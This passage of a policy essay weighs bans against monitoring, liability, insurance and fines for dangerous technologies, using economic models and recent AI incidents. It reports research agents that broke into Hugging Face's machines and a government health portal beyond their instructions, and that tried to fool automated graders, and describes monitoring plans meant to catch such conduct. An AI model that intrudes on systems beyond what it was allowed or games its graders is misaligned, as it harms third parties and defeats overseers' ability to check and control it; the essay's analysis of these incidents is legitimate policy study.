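
These cases were also easier to detect and trace than a deliberate attack would be. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, and it came forward once it understood them. It found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, although they did try to fool the automated graders. A criminal would hide his preparations and would not alert the victim. However, OpenAI was monitoring its research systems less closely than its commercial ones, so the delays may overstate how long misuse by a paying customer would go unnoticed.

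Speed makes timely detection harder. According to Willison, the agents went from first gaining access to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that they took 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed. Hugging Face's staff had to pick out the few that mattered.

Tracing an attack to its source does not settle who is responsible for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Neither the user nor the developer may have foreseen the crime, and the law does not treat the agent as a person who can be guilty. Under the fine rule, this gap lowers *p* even when tracing works perfectly. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a press report reposted by HeadTopics, Australian police did not investigate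 the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The report also describes the breach as having broken no current law. By contrast, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), wanted governments to consider enforcing their existing laws against computer intrusion before turning to new ones.

### Hosted models and private copies

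OpenAI could reconstruct both incidents because the models ran on systems it controlled and left records there. A company that offers a model as a hosted service can likewise log its customers' requests, look for suspicious patterns, and close an account while an attack is still under way. If the police later come with a warrant, the company may have records to give them.

When someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no provider to log his use. He can delete any log on his own disk or never keep one. If he rents the computer, the rental company may know who pays the bill but may not see what the model is doing. Private use therefore hides the preparation and makes the culprit harder to identify, though the victim's machines can still record the break-in.

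Logs help only if someone reads and understands them in time. A record of the Medicare breach existed from June, but nobody at OpenAI understood it until August. OpenAI maintains that its commercial safeguards would have caught the Hugging Face attack, and reports that an automated reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in a sample of the agents' records. This evidence is preliminary, and it comes from the company's own check of an attack it already knew about. Flags also help only if people take them seriously, and the staff who looked into the alert of 27 June let the test continue.

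The detection ratio therefore leads to different conclusions for hosted models and private copies. The provider of a hosted model has a fair chance of seeing misuse in time, so difficulty of detection is a better argument for requiring providers to monitor use than for banning the model. Misuse of a private copy is hard to detect, but so is possession, so a possession offence would catch few people. Publishing the weights is easier to detect, because the publisher has to do it openly for strangers to download them. A rule against release would be easy to enforce against a publisher in the country, though it would not recall copies already made.

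### Would better detection make a ban unnecessary?

An opponent of bans can object that this argument depends on how few offences investigators can now trace. If they could trace half of all offences instead of 1%, the fine for $1 million of harm would fall from $100 million to $2 million, which many companies could pay. The opponent would therefore have the government spend money on monitoring and tracing rather than forbid everyone to hold something useful. Monitoring has a drawback, because a provider that watches for attackers also reads innocent customers' requests, but those customers can still use the model.

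OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face attack lend the objection some support. The company wants automated monitors on every internal system where a model can use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a possible problem, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real one within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack, which lasted several days. But these are OpenAI's own targets, and its record earlier in the summer is a reason to wait for results.

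Outsiders also need to know what the monitors find. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted the recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to report such behaviour immediately. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the published review recommends that officials consider a reporting deadline, without setting a rule or a start date.

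The usual reply to the objection is that tracing an attacker comes too late if he has already killed many people. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI closed the case in 2010, having concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had died two years earlier, before prosecutors could charge him. Even a quick and certain identification would not have reversed the deaths.

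This reply is incomplete, because good tracing can also deter crimes. People who want to enjoy the proceeds of a crime or stay out of prison have a reason not to commit it if they expect the police to find them. The reply is much stronger for attackers who expect to die or don't care what happens to them afterwards. The only thing that helps against them is detecting the attack early enough for somebody to intervene.

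A hosted provider can sometimes detect or trace misuse of its model, but nobody can do this for a private copy. That seems a strong reason for a ban, but only for one that stops the attacker from getting the model, because the police are also unlikely to find a private copy.

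## Harm that is catastrophic or cannot be undone

An argument for banning anthrax spores needs more than the fact that death is permanent. No arrest could have brought back the people killed by the anthrax letters, but the same is true of people stabbed to death with kitchen knives, which are legal. Supporters of a ban may have any of three properties in mind.

A harm can be very large, irreversible, or of unknown probability. A financial crisis can cost trillions of dollars and put millions of people out of work, but economies usually recover. The extinction of a beetle species is permanent, though it may matter to few people. Insurers know from long records how often houses burn down, but no such record exists for the escape of a virus that a laboratory has just designed.

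These properties affect the earlier test for bans in different ways. Size raises *H*, the harm from each misuse. Irreversibility gives the state a reason to delay, in case it learns more. An unknown probability means the state can only guess *m*, the share of holders who would misuse the thing, so the cases for and against a ban are equally uncertain. A newly engineered virus has all three properties, which may be why people often fail to distinguish them.

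### The case for acting before the first catastrophe

The usual argument for early intervention starts from the fact that a court can award money to a widow, but nobody can compensate the dead. This is as true of one death as of a million, so by itself it would justify banning kitchen knives. After a disaster that killed a million people, however, even the survivors might get nothing, because no culprit could pay them all.

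The next premise is that harm can far exceed any punishment a court can impose. A court can imprison someone for life for one murder and can do little more to someone who has killed thousands. This matters both for attackers whom no penalty would deter and for people who take a small risk of a vast accident, since those who risk an accident can lose only a fraction of what they endanger.

Courts and regulators also learn from repetition. Road crashes happen every day, so officials can compare speed limits and car designs and correct their mistakes. A catastrophe that happens once leaves them only one case to learn from, and only after the damage is done. But many kinds of catastrophe have smaller versions that people can learn from first. Airlines learn from near misses, and people learned something about AI agents from the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, which killed no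 one. This premise is strong only where a hazard produces no smaller incidents or people ignore them.

Finally, a government that forbids something can allow it later, whereas a government that allows it may be unable to undo the result.

Together, these premises support acting before the harm occurs, but fences, inspections and licences also do that. The premises also do not specify how likely the catastrophe must be. Without a minimum probability, they would justify banning almost anything that someone can imagine causing a disaster.

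### What it is worth to wait

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, put a value on keeping options open, as when a developer could build on wilderness that nobody could then restore. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a company wants to release a modified insect that eats a crop pest. Nobody could recall the insect afterwards. It would be worth $10 million a year to farmers for two years, but there is a 20% chance that it also attacks native plants, which would do $70 million of damage in the second year. A laboratory study will settle the question by the end of the first year, whether or not the company has released the insect.

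| Decision | Insect harmless (80%) | Insect harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $20 million gain | $50 million loss | $6 million gain |
| Wait for the study, then decide | $10 million gain | 0 | $8 million gain |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple cost-benefit test compares releasing now with never releasing, and it favours release. Waiting is better still, because it avoids the loss if the insect turns out to be harmful. Without the study, waiting would be worth nothing, because a release in the second year would lose $4 million on average. The study raises the value of waiting from zero to $8 million, which is the quasi-option value.

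The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the company could recall a harmful insect after the first year, before it did any damage, releasing now would gain $18 million on average, far more than waiting. The result also depends on the company being able to learn in the laboratory whether the insect is harmful. If it could find out only by releasing the insect, it would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting also means losing the first year's benefit, so if that benefit were more than $12 million, releasing at once would be better despite the study.

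Quasi-option value therefore supports a pause during which somebody does the research, but not a permanent ban, because under a permanent ban nobody could act on evidence that the danger is smaller than feared.

### Charging for a hazard or capping it

A state that wants less of something can charge people for it or cap the amount. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator does not know exactly what compliance will cost firms. With a charge on pollution, firms know the price of each tonne but the regulator cannot be sure how much they will emit, while with a cap the amount is certain but the cost of meeting it is not.

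Weitzman's formula, rewritten for pollution, gives the average advantage of a charge over a cap as

σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2 × *c*²).

Here *c* is how steeply the cost of cutting one more tonne rises, *b* is how steeply the damage from one more tonne rises, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. A charge is better than a cap if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

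Suppose the regulator is typically wrong about the cost by 10, so σ² is 100, and *c* is 2. Under a charge, an error of 10 moves emissions 5 tonnes away from the target. This flexibility saves firms 25 on average, because they cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap. If *b* is 1, the swings in pollution cost the public 12.5, so the charge is better than the cap by 12.5. If *b* is 10, the swings cost the public 125, so the cap is better by 100.

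Damage rises steeply near a threshold, such as the point where a river becomes unfit for swimming. Weitzman also imagines a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them may be wasteful, but it is safer than offering a price and hoping that enough arrive. Like Shavell, he says checking whether a firm has met a standard can be much cheaper than measuring what it does.

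A ban is a cap of zero. If damage rises steeply with quantity, that supports a cap at some level, but zero is the right level only if even the first unit does more harm than good. That is plausible for sarin in private hands but not for most industrial chemicals.

Total damage can be very large even when the damage from each extra unit does not rise steeply. Climate change could do enormous harm, but according to Pizer's *Climate Change Catastrophes*, most arguments for pricing carbon assume that each extra tonne does about as much damage as the one before. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer applied a version of Weitzman's analysis to greenhouse gases and found that a price would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

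Kaplow and Shavell object that this argument for caps works only if the state has to charge a fixed rate. They argue that charges would be better than caps if the charge could rise with the harm, or if the state could correct the rate after seeing its mistake. This is a good answer for factories, but the right charge for a private owner of smallpox virus would depend on how likely he is to release it, and the state has no way of knowing that.

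### Disasters too rare to measure

Extreme events are so rare that there is too little data to estimate their probability well. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that even someone who learns correctly from all the evidence should therefore use a probability distribution with a "fat tail", which gives extreme outcomes more weight than a standard model would.

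The average loss can depend heavily on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Suppose a disaster costing $1 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and disasters become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. The $1 billion disaster adds $10 million to the average yearly loss, the $10 billion disaster adds $1 million, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 million. If disasters become only ten times rarer at each step, each step adds another $10 million, and the total grows without limit as larger disasters are included.

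Weitzman showed that under certain conditions the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Cost-benefit analysis then no longer gives a usable answer, because it would seem to justify any precaution, however expensive.

William Nordhaus, another leading climate economist, thought the conditions were too special for this to be a general guide. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) again stressed that the theorem needs particular assumptions about uncertainty and people's preferences. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* reports his view that the right level of precaution depends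 on attitudes to risk, how likely the event is, and whether society can use new knowledge to prevent it. Weitzman (2011), writing in the same symposium, said he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

The example above suggests that each of them is partly right. Real losses have a limit, if only because people can lose no more than everything they have. If the worst possible disaster costs $100 trillion, the fat-tailed total stops at $60 million a year, which a government can compare with the cost of a ban. But that is more than five times the thin-tailed total, and most of it comes from disasters that nobody has ever seen. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each assume the tail that supports their case, and the data might not show which tail is correct.

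### Losses that a ban causes

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators should buy an "option" when a harm is irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is. This means giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, he recommends special precautions against the worst case.

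Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends this extra caution partly on psychological and political grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off precautions that cost money today and bring benefits only in the distant future. He also distinguishes risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

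A ban can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies because a drug came five years late. Sunstein himself had argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because action and inaction both carry risks and the principle would forbid both.

Suppose a ban on research with a dangerous virus delays by five years a medicine that would save 1,000 lives a year. The delay leads to 5,000 deaths. If the research has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an escape that kills a million people, the ban prevents 1,000 deaths on average, so it does more harm than good. The ban saves lives on balance only if the chance of an escape is above one in 200. Lifting the ban later would not bring back the people who died waiting for the medicine. Nobody can name those people, so politicians may overlook them as easily as they overlook a distant catastrophe.

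### Smallpox, ozone and nuclear reactors

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still officially keep the virus. Most of the world now has no immunity, so an escape could kill enormous numbers of people. Because of that danger, and because hardly anyone has a lawful use for the virus, banning everyone else from keeping it is an easy decision.

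It is much harder to decide whether to destroy the last official stocks of smallpox virus. Destruction would also be irreversible, and some scientists want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. The WHO's member states have repeatedly put off the decision. A Canadian team built the related horsepox virus from pieces of DNA and published its method in 2018, so a laboratory could probably recreate smallpox from its known genetic sequence. Destroying the stocks would therefore be less final and less protective than it once seemed.

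Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, slowly thin the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, and some of them stay in the air for about a century. One refrigerator adds very little to the damage, so making it an offence to own one would achieve little. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 instead limits production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. At first it required countries to cut the main ones by half, and later amendments required a phase-out, with exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Weitzman's formula does not clearly favour a cap here, because each extra tonne probably did about as much damage as the one before. The phase-out made sense largely because industry found affordable substitutes, so little lawful value was lost, while every year of delay added damage that would last for decades.

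A nuclear accident can also do lasting harm. Four decades after the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, people still cannot live in much of the surrounding area. Yet most countries with reactors license them. Reactors produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, so a ban would mean losing a major source of power. The damage from an accident is severe but mostly regional. Regulators have also been able to learn from several accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, which weakens the argument about a first catastrophe. Licensing also lets a country change its mind, because the regulator knows where each reactor is and can order it to shut down.

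These reasons do not convince everyone. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023. A ban on private nuclear bombs is much easier to justify, since they have no lawful use that could outweigh the danger.

### How likely experts think an AI catastrophe is

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, so much of the evidence is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them.

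The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and again for a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

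| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for five, which also included environmental harm and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

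It would be a mistake to add these risks together, because they are probably correlated and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the top two rows. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the survey did not ask about the combined chance.

The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, understates this disagreement because it describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the spread of individual answers. Forecasting tournaments have given far lower probabilities, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. But the forecasting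 question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so it is a weak check on estimates of a million deaths.

The panel may also have leaned towards pessimism. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they had no proven record as forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

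The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes wide disagreement among experts, particularly about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. It says governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they may settle on measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. This is the same problem as with the insects, and the answer again depends on what tests can reveal before an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights.

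Surveys like the Delphi study can show what informed people believe and which risks worry them most, but not how often catastrophes will happen. The Delphi study also did not measure irreversibility. It counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, even though a rich country could recover from it.

The survey also had no question about which measures would work, and it did not define "pragmatic measures", so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Still, they expected such measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by almost half. If they are right, supporters of a ban can credit it only with reducing the remaining 12% chance.

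## Actors who cannot pay for the harm they cause

A company that owns $1 billion can lose no more than $1 billion in court, whether the accident it causes does $2 billion or $2 trillion in damage. Someone who plans to release sarin and die in the attack has nothing to fear from a court. Both are judgment-proof, but requiring them to buy insurance might make the company more careful and would not stop the attacker.

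### How limited assets reduce care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what limited assets do to precautions. As in his model of safety standards, a party that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), here with a loss of *L*. If it has to pay for every accident but owns only *y*, which is less than *L*, it ignores the part of the loss that it could never pay. Instead of *x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*, it minimises

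*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

The following numbers are invented, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. A project could cause a disaster costing 1,000. If *x* is spent on care, the probability of disaster is *p*(*x*) = 0.01 × e^(−*x*), so it starts at 1% and falls by a little under two-thirds with each 1 spent. More care is worthwhile until the expected harm, 1,000 × *p*(*x*), has fallen to 1, which happens when *x* is 2.30. The chance of disaster is then 0.1%.

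A company that owns 200 makes the same calculation with 200 in place of 1,000, and spends 0.69 on care. A company that owns 100 or less spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save it less than a dollar.

| Company's assets | Care if it pays for every accident | Chance of disaster | Average harm | Care if it pays only when careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.1% | 1 | 2.30 |
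| 400 | 1.39 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 2.30 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.5% | 5 | 0.69 |
| 100 or less | 0 | 1% | 10 | 0 |

The last column is for a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell found that limited assets are less of a problem under this rule, because an injurer that takes proper care owes nothing, even if an accident happens. A company with assets of 400 that must pay for every accident spends 1.39 on care and expects to pay another 1 in damages, for a total of 2.39. Under a negligence rule, it can avoid all liability by spending 2.30 on care. Companies here take proper care once they own about 368.

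That result depends on the court knowing that 2.30 is the right amount. But courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, so if every AI developer takes too little care, courts may find each of them careful enough.

Limited assets also affect whether a company starts a project. A company that owns 100 and takes no care expects to pay 1 in damages, so it will start any project worth more than 1 to it. Even with the best precautions, the project costs society an average of 3.30 in care and remaining harm. A safety standard only partly corrects this. If a regulator forces the company to spend 2.30 on care, its expected cost rises to 2.40, so it will still start a project worth 3.

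Such companies will not usually choose to insure themselves either. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses he would not have to bear without insurance. The company with 200 would spend 3.30 on full care and full insurance. Without insurance, it would spend only 1.69 on the level of care it chooses and the damages it expects to pay. In Shavell's model, injurers who dislike risk buy insurance only if they have enough assets, and those who are indifferent to risk never buy it.

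### A rich company and a poor attacker

A large AI developer has a great deal to lose. People know where it is, a regulator can inspect it, and a court can fine it or imprison its managers. Liability therefore gives it a reason to be careful, but that reason is too weak if the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth.

A malicious user who is poor may still fear prison, but one who expects to die or cannot be traced has no reason to fear any penalty. Malicious users also want the harm to happen, so they have no use for insurance against it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, accepts that insurers "will never replace the police" and that insurance can reduce only accidents.

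Shavell suggests extending liability to others who can pay and have control over the injurer, as the law already does when it holds employers responsible for their employees. An AI provider can refuse requests and close accounts, so liability for harm its users cause would give it a reason to stop them. A developer loses this control once it publishes a model's weights. Liability could still make it think harder about whether to publish, but could not get it to stop a particular user afterwards.

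### What happened when Texas drillers had to insure

Compulsory insurance turns a rare, unpayable loss into regular premiums. In Shavell's model, it works well if insurers can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly, because customers then pay lower premiums if they take full care.

If insurers cannot see how much care a company takes, compulsory insurance can make a disaster more likely. The company with 200 would pay a premium of 10 whatever it did, so it would spend nothing on care, and the chance of disaster would double from 0.5% to 1%. The premium would at least stop it from starting projects worth less than 10. Shavell expected insurers to find safety equipment easier to check than behaviour, such as how well a nuclear operator trains its staff.

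The oil and gas industry provides some of the best evidence on what happens in practice. Drillers are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, but a small firm can go bankrupt and leave the wells to the state. Under a 2001 law, Texas required every driller to have a bond or similar cover, so that money would be available even if the firm went bankrupt. The rule applied to each firm when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied the rule's effects by comparing similar firms that became subject to it at different times.

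The rule raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by roughly five percentage points, from a normal level of about 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Nearly all of the effect was among small firms. The share leaving rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in a year among the smallest fifth of firms, and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers also broke water-protection rules less often, while large drillers' record did not change.

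Some of this improvement came from better practices, but many of the worst small firms left, and most of the production moved to larger firms with better records. For a driller who could not get a bond, the rule worked like a ban. Unlike an ordinary ban, it let insurers choose whom to exclude, based on each firm's finances and safety record. The fall in abandoned wells comes from a before-and-after comparison during a period of rising oil prices, so the rule may not have caused all of it.

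Bonds have not solved the problem everywhere. The federal government has required them from gas producers on public land since the 1920s, according to The Hamilton Project (2023), yet the United States has an estimated 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged oil and gas wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that wells that earn little are especially likely to pass to firms that also earn little, and that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A rich AI developer could similarly move a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, but victims would first have to convince a court to do so.

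Shavell objects to the simpler rule of letting only rich companies take part, because it shuts out companies whose projects are worthwhile. He imagines a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage, but is so unlikely to do so that the average loss is only $100,000. An owner who could pay $100,000 should be able to run it, even if he doesn't have $2 million. For a project that could do $1 trillion of damage, requiring companies to own that much would in effect ban all but a few of the largest.

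### Sharing the bill among nuclear operators

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers would not cover an accident at a power plant. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act now requires the operator of a large reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Above that, the Act limits the industry's liability, and it is up to Congress to find more money.

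The fund can therefore pay victims even if the operator responsible goes bankrupt. It also gives operators a reason to care about safety at one another's plants. According to Trout, the private insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

But a bad accident can cost far more than $16 billion. Japan has officially estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion. The cap on liability also brings back the problem in Shavell's model, because the industry does not pay for losses above the cap.

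A similar fund for AI would have far fewer contributors than the 90 or so American reactors. If six developers each paid $160 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. They could afford much more, but even $10 billion each would cover only 6% of a $1 trillion disaster. Governments often have to step in when losses exceed what private insurers will cover. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether taxpayers should cover private AI risks in this way, when the public benefit is less clear than with vaccines or electricity. Tran also points out that AI can harm people outside the developer's country, and it may then be unclear which court can hear the case and whose law applies.

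### Insurance for frontier developers

Trout asks whether frontier AI developers could pay for a $20 billion accident, a figure he chose because it is about the most insurance any company can buy. Using financial figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many start-ups would go bankrupt. Much of what a start-up owns is software and know-how, which a court cannot easily sell, and its staff can leave. He is unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, because its ability to pay would depend on whether investors stayed after the accident.

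OpenAI has grown a great deal since then. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the company was seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It could now probably survive a $20 billion judgment, but that doesn't mean it could pay for a much larger disaster. A valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a company that had just caused a million deaths would no longer be worth $1.4 trillion. Shavell's model depends on how much the company could still pay after the accident.

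Trout also thinks that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident, and doubts that the people who run them would act very differently. He thinks the race for market share matters more, as do overconfidence and the fact that competitors benefit from any safety research a company pays for. His thought experiment isn't evidence, but it is a useful warning that developers could still move too fast even if a rule made them all able to pay.

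He nevertheless favours compulsory insurance, because insurers are not in the race to develop AI. He would require it only of the few most advanced developers and only for specified catastrophes, with cover of at least about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude risks they normally leave out, such as chemical and biological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not satisfy the rule by insuring with their own subsidiaries, as large companies often do. He would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow their engineers to assess the risks.

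The insurance market may not be able to supply this. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, but he expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million unless the government intervenes. Requiring insurance that nobody would sell would amount to a ban on frontier development. Trout does not want that, so he wants the government to threaten to make insurers offer cover jointly if developers do not set up a mutual insurer.

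The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, because they have struggled to judge how careful companies are about cybersecurity. If they are right, Shavell's model predicts that insurance would make developers less careful. Trout replies that insurers can require particular precautions even when they cannot price them, and that premiums based on a company's size would at least discourage it from expanding too fast. He also finds that insurers have priced known dangers such as nuclear accidents fairly well, but suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the outcome, though he says the company did not fund the research.

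No insurance scheme could cover the worst cases. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up almost all of it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to deal with losses that no one could pay for. He starts from strict liability, under which someone who does something unusually dangerous pays for the harm even if he was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite blasting and keeping a pet tiger, to which the law already applies this rule.

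But strict liability alone would not be enough, because most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes after which nobody could pay. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken.

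Suppose releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of a related but smaller incident costing $100 million. To make the developer bear the full risk, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million after the smaller incident, since a 10% chance of paying $10 billion also has an expected cost of $1 billion. The developer might be able to pay that, and it would have a reason to be careful long before any catastrophe.

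If the chance of a smaller incident were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, which many developers could not pay. If there were no chance of a smaller incident, a court could never impose the damages at all. Weil accepts this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, where he writes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots first.

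Developers might also prevent the smaller incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. After an agent broke into another company's computers, for example, the developer could close the loophole it had used and leave its tendency to look for loopholes unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm and the catastrophic risk are connected, so that a developer saves money mainly by taking precautions that reduce both. A court would need to understand the technology well to judge that connection.

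The law would also have to change. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damages would rarely be constitutional, and the $10 billion award is 100 times the actual damages. Hugging Face could probably have sued OpenAI for its actual losses from the July 2026 break-in, but an American court would be unlikely to add billions for what a more capable agent might have done.

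In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against critics who would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. His case is strongest for harms that range from small to large, and weaker for an engineered virus, since the first one to escape might also be the worst.

### How large the fines are

Legislators have so far relied more on act-based fines than on compulsory insurance or punitive damages. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These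 laws punish failures such as not publishing a safety plan or not reporting a serious incident.

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that level, the largest European fine would be about $2.1 billion, and less than eight minutes of revenue would cover a $1 million Californian fine.

All of these fines are tiny compared with a $1,000 billion disaster, but an act-based fine only has to outweigh what the company gains by breaking the rule. In the worked example, a company that owns $100 billion would pay $2.4 billion on average if it took full care, counting both the care and the expected damages. With no care it would pay $1 billion, so it saves $1.4 billion by being careless. A fine of $1.4 billion would remove that advantage if the company were certain to pay it. The European maximum would be enough if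 the chance of having to pay it were above two in three. The American fines would fall far short even if they were certain, unless a regulator could count hundreds of separate violations.

In the example, the rule is assumed to require the right precautions, whereas the American laws mostly require developers to publish and report what they do. A company might also fear the publicity more than the fine. Still, raising the fines would be much easier than finding $1 trillion to compensate victims, and a regulator could watch all the frontier developers because there are so few.

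### Whether inability to pay justifies a ban

If a developer could not pay for a disaster, its willingness to go ahead is poor evidence that the project is worth the danger, but its inability to pay does not show that the project is bad. In the example, the project is worth $20 billion to society, while precautions and the remaining risk together cost $3.3 billion. The project is therefore well worth doing, even if the company that runs it owns only $100 billion. Banning it would cost society almost $17 billion on average, whereas compulsory precautions, backed by large enough fines, would keep the benefit.

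The case for banning development is stronger if nobody knows which precautions work, because a regulator then has no standard to enforce and an insurer has no basis for its prices. But this is a reason to delay development until someone finds out which precautions work, and it applies even to a company that could pay for all the harm it caused.

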